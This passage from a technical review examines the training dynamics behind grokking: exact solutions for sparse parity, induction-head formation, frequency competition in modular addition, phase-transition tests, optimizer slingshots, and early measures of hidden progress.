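Barak and colleagues simplify the network until they can solve its training exactly. They divide the input into $k$ equal blocks, each containing one relevant bit. The network takes a weighted sum of the bits in each block and multiplies the $k$ sums together. They also assume gradient flow, which means that training takes infinitesimally small steps along the average gradient, with no sampling noise.

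In this network, the average gradient on every irrelevant weight is exactly zero, so those weights never move. The relevant weight in each block grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. If all of them start at 1, they stay equal, and with three relevant bits

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w \times w = w^2, \qquad w(0) = 1$$

which has the solution

$$w = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

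The weight takes half of the available time to grow from 1 to 2, and it goes to infinity at $t = 1$.

Whether the network gives the right answer depends on how large the relevant weight is compared with the noise from the rest of its block. Suppose a block has 10,000 inputs, and the irrelevant weights are all 1 or −1. Their random contributions mostly cancel, leaving a sum with a typical size of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The relevant weight has to reach about 100 to stand out from this, which happens at $t = 0.99$. A normal approximation gives the error at each point:

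| Time $t$ | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 49.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 6.5% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.1% |

By $t = 0.9$, the relevant weight has grown tenfold, but the error has fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It passes 49% at about $t = 0.971$, and nearly all of the improvement then takes place in less than 3% of the total time. Barak and colleagues prove a general version of this. With at least three relevant bits and blocks of size $n'$, the share of the time that the network spends with an error of 49% or more is at least

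$$1 - O\left((n')^{1-k/2}\right)$$

where $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. For three relevant bits, the remaining share shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n'}$, so longer inputs make the jump look more sudden.

The number of factors in the product matters as much as the threshold. With two relevant bits, the growth equation is $dw/dt = w$, so growth is exponential. With the same block size, the error would stay above 49% for about half of the time it takes to fall to 1%. With three relevant bits this share is about 97%, and with four it is more than 99.9%. The noise is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes mainly from how strongly the weights reinforce each other.

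Steady progress in this network means that the relevant weights always move in the right direction, not that they move at a constant speed. Someone who measured the weight at $t = 0.5$ would find that it had grown from 1 to 2, which is real progress. But if they extended a straight line through those two points, they would predict success much too late. The line reaches 100 at $t = 49.5$, while the weight reaches it at $t = 0.99$.

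Some of this behavior is specific to the idealization. The loss in this calculation keeps falling as the outputs get larger, so the weights grow to infinity, whereas with an ordinary loss they would stop growing once the answers were right. The result also requires the product of the relevant weights to be positive at the start, which happens only half the time when their signs are random. For training with noisy batches of any size, Barak and colleagues prove that the network learns within a bounded number of steps, but not that it follows this curve.

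In Barak and colleagues' networks whose 1,000 neurons raised their inputs to the $k$-th power, the error fell steadily from the beginning when the batches were large. Their networks with ReLUs had long flat stretches at every batch size, and they leave the reason for this difference open. Accelerating growth from a small start is common on this task, but the choice of activation function can make the early progress visible.

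### Parts that help only in combination

In the idealized network, each relevant weight grows slowly because the others are small. The same could happen in any circuit whose parts are useful only together. For example, suppose a circuit's strength is the product $uv$ of two parts, and each part grows at a rate equal to the size of the other. If both start at exactly zero, neither ever grows. If both start at 0.01, they grow exponentially, and the circuit's strength increases from 0.0001 to 1 in 4.6 units of time. Halfway through that time, its strength is only 0.01.

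Barak and colleagues built a task in which a network's first layer can't learn without the layers after it. The network squares its inputs in each of two successive layers, so it can compute the product of four bits as a product of two products. A single squaring layer can't represent anything that correlates with the product of four bits, so training the first layer alone gives it an average gradient of zero. When they trained all the layers together, the later layers gave the first one a gradient it could learn from. Networks with only two neurons in the first layer and one in the second then learned every case with up to four relevant bits, in all ten random trials.

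Nanda and colleagues discuss the same problem for induction heads, a two-part circuit in language models that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains the tokens (units of text) "8 3 1" and later another "8", the circuit predicts "3". The first part, a previous-token head, records at each position which token came just before it. The second part, the induction head, searches for a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position. The induction head can't work without these records, and the records are useless without the induction head, so training should not reinforce either part before the other exists.

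Nanda and colleagues consider three ways such a circuit could still form. One is the evolutionary explanation, in which one part is useful by itself and the other develops later, as a light-sensitive membrane may have come before the lens of an eye. To test whether the circuit can form when neither part is useful alone, they trained a transformer on random tokens with one repeated stretch. In this data, the previous token gives no information about the next one unless a second part detects the repetition, so a previous-token head is useless by itself. The induction circuit formed anyway, with a sharp drop in the loss, so the evolutionary explanation can't fully account for how such circuits form.

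A random walk could also bring the network to a half-formed circuit, which gradient descent would then complete. Nanda and colleagues doubt this is enough, because such a circuit takes up only a small region of the possible weights. Their measurements of networks trained on modular addition also show progress well before the jump in test accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues favor an explanation based on the lottery ticket hypothesis of Frankle and Carbin. A randomly initialized network already contains weak versions of many possible circuits, mixed together. Most of them don't help, so the gradient pushes them in no consistent direction, while the few useful ones get a small, noisy but consistent push and gradually come to dominate. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens also passes on a little information about the previous one. An induction head could use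 this information slightly, and training would then improve both heads. Nanda and colleagues suspect that all three explanations play some part, and that random motion might be what first makes such a head attend slightly more to the previous token.

On this explanation, a circuit should form slowly at first and then faster. While every part is rough, improving any one hardly lowers the loss, so the gradients are small. As the parts improve, each makes the others more useful, and all the gradients grow together. Nanda and colleagues present this as speculation. The exact solution for sparse parity shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show that induction heads form that way, because neither study measured how the gradients on the two heads changed together.

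### How frequencies compete

More direct theory exists for modular addition. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. They usually trained on all 529 pairs, so they could study how the circuit forms without a memorizing component.

We would expect waves in the weights almost from the definition of the Fourier circuit, and each trained neuron did have a single frequency $\omega$. Its input weights followed $\alpha\cos(\omega j + \phi)$, where $j$ is the input number, and its output weights followed $\beta\cos(\omega j + \psi)$, where $j$ is the answer. The phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ determine where each wave peaks, and the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase.

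The reason is easiest to see for a neuron that squares its input, the case on which most of the theory concentrates. For inputs $a$ and $b$, its contribution to the score of answer $c$ contains the product

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)+2\phi)\,\cos(\omega c+\psi)$$

which equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\omega(a+b-c)+2\phi-\psi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\omega(a+b+c)+2\phi+\psi)$$

The first term is the wave that the Fourier circuit needs. At the right answer, it is proportional to $\cos(2\phi-\psi)$, so it helps most when $\psi = 2\phi$. It contributes nothing when $\psi$ is a quarter turn away from $2\phi$, and it lowers the right answer's score when $\psi$ is half a turn away. The second term is noise. He et al. found that the phases of neurons with the same frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle, so the noise cancels when the network adds up their contributions.

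At random initialization, every neuron contains a little of each frequency. He et al. prove that these frequencies compete within the neuron, and that which one wins depends on their initial sizes and how well their phases line up. A frequency that starts large and well aligned grows exponentially faster than the others until it dominates. They also call this a lottery ticket mechanism, but here the tickets are frequencies within one neuron, not whole circuits spread over several layers.

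A simplified calculation shows how a small lead can become decisive. The strength of the useful wave is proportional to $\alpha^2\beta$, because squaring uses the input wave twice and the output wave once. That is a product of three factors, as in sparse parity with three relevant bits. If the phases are aligned and the input and output waves grow in proportion, their common size $s$ follows roughly

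$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s^2, \qquad s = \frac{s_0}{1 - s_0 t}$$

in suitable units, while the weights are still small. Suppose one frequency starts at 1 and another at 0.8. At $t = 0.99$ the first has reached 100 and the second only 3.8, so a lead of 25% has turned into a factor of 26. If the second frequency also started out of alignment, it would fall even further behind at first, although its phases would shift into line during training.

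This competition explains why a neuron settles on one frequency, but not why a whole transformer uses only about five. In He and colleagues' main network, different neurons settled on different frequencies, and all 11 possible frequencies remained, as is usual with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding. In the example run, all neurons share a trainable embedding, which may make frequencies compete across the whole network. The proof treats neurons separately, so it doesn't cover competition between them.

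The repeated run from 575-lab used the same seed but ended with different frequencies. This is compatible with the theory if some frequencies were nearly tied, because growth that magnifies a small lead can also magnify a rounding error. Sparse parity was more predictable because only one set of bits is correct, whereas many sets of frequencies can solve modular addition.

Memorization must also account for part of the slow start in a grokking run. The parity calculation and the competition between frequencies both assume that the gradient from the loss stays at full strength, but most of it disappears once the network has memorized its training set. A circuit that is still small at that point has both weak parts and a weak gradient, so it could grow much more slowly than it would on fresh examples.

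He et al. divide grokking into memorization and two stages of generalization. They argue that a disturbed form of the competition between frequencies already occurs during memorization, and that weight decay later removes the remaining noise and concentrates the weights on the winning frequencies. They compare these stages with the three in Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), which are lazy learning, then independent feature learning, then interactive feature learning.

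If the competition does begin that early, the final frequencies should have a lead before circuit formation starts. The checkpoints from 575-lab give some support for this. At epoch 1,000, the four final frequencies already accounted for 12% of the embedding's variance, compared with about 7% if all 56 had been equally strong. Nanda and colleagues found that restricted loss was still high at that stage in the example run, but a frequency can be ahead of the others long before it is strong enough to help predict answers. However, the strongest of the four at epoch 1,000 had fallen to third by the end of the run.

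## Whether gradual growth rules out a leap to a distant solution

People who call grokking a leap may mean that the network's behavior changes abruptly, that the mechanism behind the new behavior appears abruptly, that the network reaches the new solution by chance, or that the new solution is very different from the old one, however the network got there. Evidence against one of these claims may not be evidence against the others.

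| Claim | Example run |
|---|---|
| Behavior changes abruptly | True of both test accuracy and test loss |
| The mechanism appears abruptly | False if it means all at once, but growth speeds up near the jump |
| The network gets there by chance | Unlikely, because training had a consistent direction and no sampling noise |
| The new solution is unlike the old one | True |

Restricted and excluded loss contradict the claim that the mechanism appears all at once, and they are part of the evidence against the claim that training finds it by chance. They are consistent with a distant solution, and they show how different the memorizing and generalizing solutions are.

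How abrupt the circuit's growth appears depends partly on which stretch of the curve one emphasizes. Nanda and colleagues stress that the circuit forms well before the jump. But in 2022, Nanda had described the same set-up as having a separate stage, from about epoch 8,000 to 12,000, in which restricted loss fell rapidly, slightly ahead of test loss. On that description, the circuit itself changes suddenly after thousands of epochs of slower growth.

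### What a gradual curve can show

According to the argument from gradual growth, the circuit develops smoothly throughout the plateau, so the network must be moving toward the general solution rather than finding it by chance. Nanda wrote in 2022 that this smooth development disproved the random-walk hypothesis.

Smooth growth alone can't rule out a leap to a distant solution, because training always moves in small steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, AdamW usually changes each weight by at most about 0.001 per epoch, apart from weight decay. Weights in a layer with 128 inputs often start at a typical size of $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.09, so a weight moving in one direction at full speed could change by that much in about 90 epochs. Even a circuit that formed as fast as the optimizer allowed would produce a smooth curve if measured every epoch. The 8,000 epochs the circuit took to form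 are more informative than the smoothness, because the step size would have allowed much faster growth.

A slow, steady rise can still mislead if the researcher uses the final network to decide what to measure. Suppose that 200,000 weights each take an independent random walk with no preferred direction. Let $x_t$ be the list of their displacements from the start after $t$ steps, and $T$ the length of the run. The share of the final displacement that the network has covered by step $t$ is

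$$\frac{x_t \cdot x_T}{\|x_T\|^2} \approx \frac{t}{T}$$

Halfway through the run, this share is 50%, plus or minus about 0.1 percentage points. The walk seems to head straight for its destination only because the researcher chose the direction after seeing where it ended. Restricted loss has a similar weakness, because its key frequencies come from the finished network. It shows that a partial circuit existed on the plateau, but a random path to a complete circuit could also have passed through partial ones.

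Evidence of direction must therefore come from measurements that don't depend on the end point. One is the sum of squared weights, which fell smoothly during circuit formation, whereas an unbiased random walk would increase it on average. Some of the early fall may have come from rebalancing between layers. If one layer's weights double and the next layer's halve, their product stays the same, but the sum of squares is smallest when the layers are equally large. Nanda noticed that the MLP weights shrank between about epochs 1,000 and 3,000 until they matched the other layers. Another measurement is excluded loss maximized over all 56 frequencies, which reportedly gives broadly similar curves.

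The example run also used full-batch training, so noise from sampling minibatches can't have driven it. The remaining sources of chance are the starting weights and rounding. Training without noise can still move erratically if it is unstable, so the lack of minibatches doesn't by itself show that the run moved in a consistent direction. But the weights also shrank, and the network did not grok without weight decay or another restraint. Together, these facts make it unlikely that this run reached the solution by chance.

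### A steady path to a different solution

In 2022, Nanda described the plateau as a path that interpolates between the memorized and the general solution. As in the efficiency account, training favors any change that lets the network produce the same answers with smaller weights, and regularities in the data make such changes possible. For example, Nanda notes that $a+b$ equals $b+a$, so one stored answer can serve for two pairs, which would halve the number of stored answers. In the example run, only about 30% of the training pairs have their mirror image in the training set, so the reduction would be closer to 15%. Larger reductions require regularities that connect more pairs, and the Fourier circuit uses the one that connects all of them.

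Nanda was surprised that a network could move between two such different solutions while still getting the training examples right. Small steps can connect the solutions because such a path exists, but that doesn't make the solutions similar. Over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, weight decay would shrink any weight that gradient updates didn't maintain to about one three-thousandth of its size, so training could replace nearly everything in the network without a sudden step.

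Excluded loss confirms that the solution changed. At epoch 1,400 the network did not need the key frequencies to get its training examples right, but by the end of training it did. If the early network answered 1% of the test pairs correctly, the early and final networks would disagree on about 69% of all pairs in the table, while agreeing on every training pair.

Someone who judged the network by its behavior at epoch 1,400 would have wrongly predicted the result of further training, even while correctly describing the network at that point. It answered the training pairs perfectly, as the final network did, and its failures on other pairs gave no sign that it would later succeed on them. The internal measures might have improved this forecast only slightly at that epoch, because restricted loss was still high and excluded loss had only just stopped falling.

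Some researchers define the transition by how much the solutions before and after it differ. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) proposes that networks pass between phases whose internal representations differ in complexity, and that this change, rather than a change in weight size, is the central mechanism of grokking. This can be true whether the complexity changes over ten epochs or ten thousand.

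### A sharp boundary between end states

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking is a phase transition in the strict sense, one that keeps getting sharper as the system grows. They used the modulus as the system's size and varied the share of the addition table in the training set, always using a two-layer transformer with weight decay. They trained 50 random seeds for each combination of 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251 and 10 data fractions from 15 to 80%, for a total of 6,500 addition runs.

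Their measure is the extent to which the network's hidden activity on held-out pairs concentrates in a few directions. If $p_j$ is the share of the variance along the $j$-th strongest of $d$ directions, they compute

$$m = \ln\frac{p_1 + \dots + p_5}{p_6 + \dots + p_d}$$

If the five strongest directions carry 90% of the variance, $m$ is 2.2, and if they carry 99%, it is 4.6. Bi and colleagues averaged $m$ over the last 40 measurements of each run. With larger moduli, this average rose from low to high over a narrower range of data fractions.

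To locate the boundary, they combined the seeds in a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard tool for studying phase transitions:

$$U_4 = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

The brackets denote averages over seeds. At a genuine transition, the curves of $U_4$ for different system sizes should cross at nearly the same point. Here they crossed near a data fraction of 39%, with no significant drift as the modulus grew. In a second set of runs, with six primes up to 397 and 11 fractions between 36 and 46%, they crossed near 42%, and the spread of the crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019. The location is not universal, since the example run, which used a different transformer, grokked on 30% of the table.

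The main evidence against a smooth crossover is how much $m$ varies between seeds, which peaks near the boundary. In a smooth crossover, this peak should stop growing once the system is large enough, while in a phase transition it should keep growing. Bi and colleagues compared a power law, which grows without limit, with a curve that levels off, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference in scores reflects only the fit. The power law scored better by 11.4 in the first set of runs and by 16.8 in the second. If each prime contributed one data point, the squared errors of the levelling-off curve in the second set were about 16 times as large as those of the power law.

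The levelling-off curve has the form $1 - e^{-bp}$, where $p$ is the modulus, and can never rise faster than in proportion to $p$. The test would probably also have favoured the power law for a crossover whose peak rose faster than that at first and levelled off only beyond $p = 397$. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one simple alternative rather than every possible crossover.

Their results also don't settle what kind of transition it is. In a continuous transition, the system's state changes without a jump, while in a first-order transition, two distinct states coexist at the boundary, as ice and water do at the melting point. When the researchers extrapolated the lowest value of $U_4$ to infinite size, they got about zero from the first set of runs and −0.67 ± 0.11 from the second. The negative value hints at a first-order transition, but the distribution of $m$ across seeds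 had one peak, and coexisting states should produce two. A skewed distribution with one peak can also make $U_4$ negative (an exponential distribution gives −1), so the negative value is compatible with the single peak.

Bi and colleagues compare the states in which networks end up, not the paths by which they get there, so their result is compatible with smooth change over time. For example, let the strength $s$ of a circuit follow

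$$\frac{ds}{dt} = (f - f_c)\,s(1-s)$$

where $f$ is the data fraction and $f_c$ the boundary. After enough training, $s$ is close to 0 for every network below the boundary and close to 1 for every network above it. The boundary between end states is perfectly sharp in the limit of long training, yet $s$ changes smoothly in every run. Networks just above the boundary also take the longest, since halving the distance to $f_c$ doubles the time they need. That resembles the long delays Power and colleagues saw with small training sets.

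The end states may also depend on when training stopped. Each run lasted up to 40,000 steps with 512 examples per step. At a data fraction of 40%, that is about 18,000 passes through the training set for a modulus of 53, but only about 325 for a modulus of 397. Some networks below the boundary might have generalized with more time, as Varma and colleagues' slowest run did after millions of epochs. Bi and colleagues raise the related concern that a network of fixed width could lack the capacity for moduli well beyond those they tested.

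### Neurons that switch one at a time

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, predict a first-order transition. They compare grokking to the compression of water vapor. Droplets form at a certain density, and more of the vapor turns into liquid as compression continues. In their theory, the droplets correspond to neurons that have learned part of the rule.

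They consider networks trained with noisy gradients until the statistics of the weights stop changing, and calculate how those statistics depend on noise strength, the amount of data and network width. With a lot of noise, every neuron's weights scatter around zero along the directions that matter for the task. With less noise, some neurons' weights settle at values that match the rule while others stay near zero, which is the mixed phase. With even less noise, all the neurons match the rule.

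For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues analyze a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. For a modulus of 401 and 1,000 neurons, they calculate that the mixed phase starts at a noise variance of 0.227 and ends at 0.175. The error falls by 30% between those two points. They also trained 200 networks on a different task, learning a linear function with a small cubic correction. When they scaled up the network, the data and the input together, the transition near a noise variance of 0.18 became sharper, as the strict definition requires.

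The mixed phase shows how a circuit could grow gradually even if its parts change abruptly. A single neuron has either adopted the rule or not, with little in between, but the share of neurons that have adopted it can rise steadily. Restricted loss depends on the combined output of all the neurons, so it could fall smoothly even if they switched abruptly, one after another.

The theory doesn't describe training over time, though. It compares networks that have already settled, and its transition occurs as the noise, data or width changes from one network to the next. The modular addition analysis includes every pair of inputs, so there are no held-out examples, and Rubin and colleagues note that their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance. The theory is better at explaining why useful features can appear suddenly as these conditions change than why generalization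 comes long after memorization.

### Waiting for a lucky escape

Away from equilibrium, first-order transitions can involve chance. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid below its freezing point until a crystal happens to form. If a memorizing network were stuck in a similar state, the plateau would last until a rare fluctuation occurred, and grokking would be a chance leap.

The usual law for such escapes, which Arrhenius proposed for chemical reactions, is that the average wait $\tau$ grows exponentially with the height $B$ of the barrier relative to the strength $T$ of the noise:

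$$\tau \propto e^{B/T}$$

If $B/T$ is 10, doubling the noise shortens the wait by a factor of about 150.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a law of this kind. He used a measure of free energy that combines a network's loss with its complexity,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ the loss and $\lambda$ the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the nearby weight settings perform almost as well. He trained 500 networks on 40% of the table for addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. For these, he plotted the logarithm of the time from memorization to generalization against the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped in the direction he expected, but it had a low $R^2$, meaning that it explained little of the variation. In a second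 experiment with 60 very small networks on another task, the sign of the slope depended on how he identified transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

Even with a better fit, this would be weak evidence for a chance escape. Lakkapragada measured the difference in free energy between the start and end states, but an escape rate depends on the height of the barrier between them. He leaves measuring barriers to future work. His sample also excludes the 332 networks that didn't grok, some of which may have had the longest waits. The paper's sign conventions are inconsistent, so it is unclear whether the fitted slope means that larger drops in free energy took more or less time.

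Kozyrev uses random motion to make a different prediction. A random walk needs about $N^2$ steps to cover the distance that a directed walk covers in $N$, so if both stages cover similar distances, the time to generalize should be about the square of the time to memorize. Power and colleagues' division run fits this, with roughly $10^3$ steps to memorize and $10^6$ to generalize. But the prediction is hard to test because it depends so much on when memorization ends. In 575-lab's re-run of the example set-up, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, which gives a prediction of about 18,500 epochs, within a factor of two of the actual delay. In the original run, the memorization phase ended at epoch 1,400, which gives about 2 million. Neither run used minibatches, so the closer match can't be evidence of random motion.

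A chance escape can produce a curve that looks like grokking. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that learns one pattern in its data, gets stuck, and learns a second only after noise pushes it out. When the training data are sparse, test error stays well above training error until both fall abruptly. This network can't memorize its training sample, so its training error is still too high on the plateau and falls when it escapes. The network in the example run, by contrast, had already fitted its training examples. The paper suggests that "grokking" may cover several different mechanisms that look alike.

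The plateau could also last a long time without a barrier. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues compared grokking to the relaxation of glass, which slowly approaches equilibrium. They found that general solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than memorized ones, and that the number of accessible states doesn't drop sharply between the two. If so, there is no narrow gap that the network must find by luck, and the delay would come from how training explores the space. Bi and colleagues think the shared boundary across moduli fits a phase transition better than a general slowdown of this kind.

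Waiting times across many networks would be a better test of a chance leap than the shape of a single curve. If the leap is equally likely at every moment, the probability that a network has not yet leapt after time $t$ is $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the average wait. With an average wait of 10,000 epochs, about 10% of networks would leap within 1,000 epochs and about 14% would take more than 20,000. A network that had gone 9,000 epochs without leaping would still take another 10,000 on average.

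To test whether the jump happens by chance or follows steady progress, a researcher could save one checkpoint early on the plateau and another late, then train many copies of each with different minibatches. If the jump is equally likely at every step, both groups should take equally long on average after copying. If the network makes steady progress, the later copies should jump sooner and their times should cluster. If the jump happens by chance, more noise should also shorten the wait roughly exponentially, and progress measures should stay flat until just before the jump.

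Existing results can rule out a memoryless wait in some cases. In all 20 of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's runs, held-out accuracy was still zero at update 4,500 and above 90% by update 12,000. If a memoryless wait began at the start of training, each run would have at most a 35% chance of jumping in that interval, whatever the average wait, and the chance of all 20 doing so would be less than one in a billion. Even if the wait began only at update 4,000, the chance would be under 1%. Sparse parity experiments also show fewer early successes than a memoryless search would produce.

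Lin and Wang's even-or-odd task looks more like a chance leap, because restricted loss gave almost no warning of the jump. But in one of their runs, brief changes in weight decay consistently shifted the time of generalization, except when they were made early in the plateau. In a process without memory, a temporary change would have no effect after it ended, so only the early part of that plateau could have involved more wandering.

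### Jolts from the optimizer

Training can also change a network abruptly without relying on sampling noise. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (*The Slingshot Mechanism*, 2022) trained a two-layer transformer on modular division, using Adam without weight decay and a setup nearly the same as Power and colleagues'. The network fitted the training examples by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000.

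In between, the network went through repeated cycles, which Thilak and colleagues call slingshots. In each cycle, the weights of the last layer grew rapidly while the features, the output of the earlier layers, barely changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, the last layer stopped growing, and the features changed quickly. They found that without weight decay or other explicit regularization, grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots.

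The likely cause is how Adam sets its step size. It divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent size plus a small constant $\epsilon$. If the gradient stays at one millionth, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 moves the weight by one billionth. Adam with the same learning rate and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ moves it by almost 0.001, about as far as it would with a large gradient. Steps of that size can overshoot where the loss surface is strongly curved. Thilak and colleagues suggest that the growing last layer increases the curvature until an overshoot moves the weights into another region.

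Thilak and colleagues tested the link between slingshots and grokking directly by changing Adam's $\epsilon$. Larger values produced fewer slingshots and later grokking, and at $10^{-5}$ neither occurred within 500,000 steps. The test doesn't completely isolate slingshots, because a larger $\epsilon$ also shrinks all of Adam's steps when gradients are small. They admit that they have no satisfactory theory of the effect.

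Slingshots are the best candidate for an abrupt change in the mechanism itself, but they don't make grokking a matter of luck, since they also appeared in full-batch training on 200 images, where there was no sampling noise. It is also unclear whether the general solution appears in a single slingshot. Thilak and colleagues measured how much the features changed from one step to the next, not what the features computed, and a typical run had several slingshots over which progress could have accumulated. Nanda and colleagues' two-layer transformer showed fairly smooth hidden progress despite similar instabilities.

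Grokking can happen without slingshots. With well-chosen weight decay, Thilak and colleagues' network generalized about as well and much sooner, with no clear slingshot. Kumar and colleagues got delayed generalization from plain gradient descent, which doesn't produce slingshots. The example run used strong weight decay. Power and colleagues' division run used none, so its late rise in test accuracy may well have involved sudden internal changes that the example run lacked.

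## Detecting hidden progress without knowing the finished circuit

Nobody watching the example run could have used restricted or excluded loss to predict when test accuracy would jump, even though the Fourier circuit had been growing long before then. Nanda and colleagues write that they lack a general notion of criticality, a way to tell at which value of a progress measure behavior changes. A forecaster would need to find that value and extrapolate the measure to it. Finding it is difficult because the jump depends on the memorized noise as well as the circuit, and extrapolating is difficult because the circuit's growth speeds up.

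The two losses also took a lot of manual work to develop, and they apply only to small networks on one task. Nanda and colleagues describe three ways progress measures might still work for larger models. First, researchers might learn to reverse-engineer large models as fully as the example network, and then use the parts of each mechanism as measures. Nanda and colleagues are unsure whether this will succeed, or whether every mechanism has an explanation humans can understand. The second way, which they find relatively plausible, is that researchers fully understand only small models, but recognize fragments of the same mechanisms in large ones and track those. Third, if large models remain opaque, researchers might use the output of automated tools that nobody can interpret, or task-independent measures first tested on small, well-understood networks.

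A task-independent measure could have three uses. It could help explain a jump afterwards, as restricted and excluded loss do. It could serve as a warning by showing that a network is changing while test accuracy is still flat, even if nobody knows what is changing. Or it could forecast which behavior will change and when. A warning has to come before the jump, and it should not appear in networks that never generalize. A forecast has to be early and specific enough that it could be proved wrong.

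### Oscillations early in training

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used only the first 400 steps of training to predict grokking. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the table for addition modulo 97, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they removed the slow trend from the early training loss and computed the variance of what remained, which measures how strongly the loss oscillated. A map of these variances across the settings resembled a map of accuracy on held-out pairs after 10,000 steps. One network in the study fitted its training examples within 300 steps and generalized at about step 7,000, so a signal at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps before generalization.

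The maps include networks that never generalized within the 10,000 steps, which makes this a better test than one that looks only at successes. But Notsawo and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, without a threshold or an error rate. Learning rate and weight decay also affect both the early loss and the final accuracy, so the oscillations may add nothing to what an experimenter already knows from the settings. Comparing networks that share the same settings but start from different random seeds would show whether the oscillations add anything. They also don't predict when a network will generalize, or even whether generalization will be delayed, because Notsawo and colleagues count every network that generalizes as grokking.

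The idea came partly from slingshots. But networks can grok without slingshots, so even if early oscillations are related to them, a loss curve without early oscillations doesn't rule out a later jump in test accuracy.

Notsawo and colleagues do estimate timing, but from the amount of training data. If $r$ is the share of the table in the training set, the step at which networks generalized roughly followed

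$$t(r) = a\,r^{-\gamma} + b$$

with constants that they fitted to many earlier runs. If $\gamma$ were 2 and $b$ negligible, halving the training set would quadruple the wait. They used this curve to decide when to give up on a run, allowing 1,000 steps beyond the predicted time. Networks with unusually slow settings could therefore count as failures when they only needed longer.

### Avalanches in the gradient

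A measure that Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, proposes comes from a model of earthquakes. The gradient has one number for each weight. Wang places these numbers on the nodes of a random graph that doesn't follow the network's own wiring, and treats the largest 10% as active. Each active node passes 30% of its value to its neighbors, which can make some of them active too, and the process repeats up to 20 times. The size of an avalanche is the total number of activations. Wang then compares networks with different numbers of weights $N$ and fits the exponent $D$ in

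$$s_{\max} \propto N^{D}$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest avalanche in an epoch. Random gradients with no structure give a $D$ of about 1, because the avalanches simply grow in proportion to the network.

For transformers trained on addition modulo 59, $D$ averaged 1.12 before the jump and 0.92 after it. Wang reports that 100 to 200 epochs before the jump, $D$ already differed between networks that grokked and those that didn't. At epoch 100, it was about 1.02 for those that grokked and 1.75 for the others. Over the 17-fold range of sizes in the main analysis, avalanches would grow 18-fold at the first value and 147-fold at the second.

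The gap is large, but it would be hard to use as a warning. $D$ is a slope across networks of several widths, so it can't be computed from a single training run. The time to the jump ranged from 29 to 3,000 epochs, so some of the networks that grokked may already have generalized by epoch 100. The two groups also contain different mixes of widths, which could account for part of the gap.

The fall through 1 isn't visible during training either, because it appears only after Wang lines up the runs by the time of their jumps, which nobody knows beforehand. On XOR, the task of telling whether two bits differ, $D$ rose through 1 instead of falling, so on a new task it would be unclear which direction to watch for. XOR has only four inputs and Wang trained on all of them, so there were no unseen inputs to generalize to. Wang suggests using a threshold on $D$ to classify runs early but gives no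 false-alarm rate.

### Loops in the embedding

The Fourier circuit places numbers on circles, so an obvious approach is to look for loops without specifying any frequencies. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) does this with persistent homology. The method treats each number's embedding as a point and connects all points within some distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance. A loop appears when the connections first close around a hole and disappears when the hole fills in. The longer a loop lasts, the more likely it is to be real structure.

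Tang and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks without attention on addition with moduli of 113, 149 and 197, using five seeds for each setting. In the transformers with a modulus of 197, the most persistent loop had a score of about 0.08 during the plateau and 0.20 to 0.25 after generalization. But the topology changed about 1,000 steps after test accuracy did. In the networks without attention, the two changed at about the same time. This fits earlier evidence that embeddings become organized late. Loops can therefore help confirm what kind of solution a network has reached, but in these runs they did not change before test accuracy did.

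As a control, Tang and colleagues shuffled some training labels to make the rule harder to learn. With up to 10% shuffled, transformers still grokked, and the rank correlation between test accuracy and the persistence of the main loop in the embedding was between 0.69 and 0.80. With 20% shuffled, they didn't generalize within 60,000 steps, and the correlation was only 0.08. The low correlation alone proves little, because no measure can correlate strongly with an accuracy that barely changes, but the curves also show the loops weakening as more labels are shuffled. The measure works less well on tasks without a circular structure, such as MNIST, where the main loop strengthened slowly, with no sharp change.

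Other general measures change when test accuracy jumps. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) estimates a network's algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that could reproduce it. Complexity fell sharply as accuracy rose, in both 2-layer and 48-layer networks. According to *Two Speeds of Learning*, Merrill and colleagues (2023) found that the weights contributing to the output became sparse when grokking began.

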